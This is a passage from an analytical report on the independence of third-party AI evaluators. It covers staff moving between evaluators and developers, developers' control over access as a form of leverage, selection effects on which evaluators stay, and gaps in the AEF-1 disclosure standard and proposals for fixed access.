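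Researchers move between evaluators and developers in both directions. Among the dismissed researchers, Balesni was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before she returned to OpenAI in 2025. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and later worked on its report about internal models at OpenAI and other companies. Evaluators gain knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere when they hire from developers. They also lose experienced staff to companies that can pay more, and may then have to evaluate their former colleagues' work.

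The shortage makes a developer's control over staffing more powerful. Transluce employees need OpenAI's approval to work inside the company. OpenAI can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, which is reasonable for people who will see confidential systems. But if only three people at an evaluator understand a particular method, rejecting one of them removes a third of its expertise in that method, whereas a larger evaluator could send somebody else.

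For work inside developers, evaluators therefore seem to be limited first by access and then by a shortage of qualified people. Studies that don't need the developer's permission are limited by money and staff instead. A university that wants to test a public model with hundreds of volunteers, for example, can start as soon as it has both.

### How access can work like payment

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money may still depend on the developer for inside access. That access lets it produce findings that nobody else can, which helps it publish, recruit and persuade donors. A developer that can withdraw the access can therefore pressure the evaluator much as a paying client can.

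The earlier calculation about softened reports applies here too. Suppose an evaluator receives $10 million a year from donors, and $4 million of that depends on its access to one developer. If it refuses to soften a finding, it loses the $4 million. If it softens the finding and is caught, it loses all $10 million. On money alone, it should refuse only if the chance of being caught is above 40%. The threshold would be the same if the $4 million were instead fees paid by the developer.

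A developer's control over access can influence an evaluator even if the developer makes no threat. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. OpenAI may therefore be deciding how much more access to give at about the time it reads Transluce's first report. An evaluator in Transluce's position could decide to leave out a weakly supported criticism without being asked, and might sincerely believe this was good judgement.

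Developers' control over access can also change which evaluators remain, even if none of them softens a report. Suppose half of evaluators are strict and half are lenient, and each year developers invite back 90% of the lenient ones and 60% of the strict ones. After three years, 73% of the lenient evaluators still have access, compared with 22% of the strict ones. Strict evaluators have fallen from half of those with access to less than a quarter. Every published report could be honest, but developers would have influenced the overall picture by choosing who wrote them.

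Commercial ties strengthen this pressure, because an evaluator may want to keep working with the developer after the evaluation ends. Goodfire can use its work at OpenAI to try its own tools on some of the most advanced models. Accenture, Anthropic's embedded evaluator, needs Anthropic's permission to see internal systems, and some of its consulting business depends on Anthropic's products.

The pressure has limits. METR published embarrassing findings about OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI still signed a new agreement with it less than three months later. Shutting METR out would also have made people ask what OpenAI was hiding. A well-known evaluator can use publicity to bargain, as Apollo did when Meinke complained in December. A small university group whose exclusion nobody would notice has much less bargaining power.

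Evaluators could bargain together by refusing terms below an agreed minimum. The Forum's letter is a step towards this, but it did not bind its signatories. Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed it in a personal capacity, and two months later Transluce accepted terms that fall short of it on both access and publication. One evaluator has little reason to refuse if the developer can invite another. Refusing would also have left the public with no report from Transluce, so accepting a limited pilot and describing its limits openly was defensible.

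### What a disclosure standard can fix

The Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations in about 19 pages, including a checklist. Under the standard, the developer must not control the evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have already used it, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

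*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard misses several common conflicts of interest. Its employment question covers people who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not people who left such a job last month or hope to start one next month. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors to consider competing interests from the previous 48 months.

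When METR assessed Anthropic before the company's share offering, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The correct answer to the question about simultaneous employment, which didn't cover job talks, was still "No". Bak-Coleman found out about the talks from METR's own disclosures, which went beyond what that question required. There is no evidence that the evaluator went easy on Anthropic, and METR's published conclusion was less favourable than the company's. A fixed waiting period would still be safer than relying on each evaluator to volunteer that they are in job talks.

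AEF-1 also doesn't expressly stop one developer from controlling an organisation that evaluates its rival. It would require Goodfire only to disclose Anthropic's stake, if Anthropic still holds it. American heart specialists are stricter when writing medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing drug or device maker may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

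The prospect of future access is harder to put into a checklist, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address it. An evaluator can disclose that it hopes to be invited back, but almost every evaluator hopes so, and a reader can't tell whether the hope changed the report.

Disclosure may even make matters worse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reviews evidence on advisers who reveal their conflicts of interest. The advisers felt freer to give biased advice, and the people they advised generally didn't discount it enough. Some people also felt more pressure to follow the advice, because rejecting it would suggest that they distrusted the adviser. That pressure is probably weaker for someone reading a public report than for a patient talking to a doctor. Discounting too little is more worrying, since readers of evaluations may have no idea how much to discount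 them.

Fixed access would deal with the pressure more directly. If OpenAI committed to the 2027 assessment before seeing Transluce's first report, Transluce would have less to lose by criticising OpenAI. A law could go further by giving qualified evaluators a right of entry, as resident inspectors have at American nuclear plants. The developer would still need a way to exclude an evaluator who posed a security risk, but another body could decide whether the exclusion was justified.
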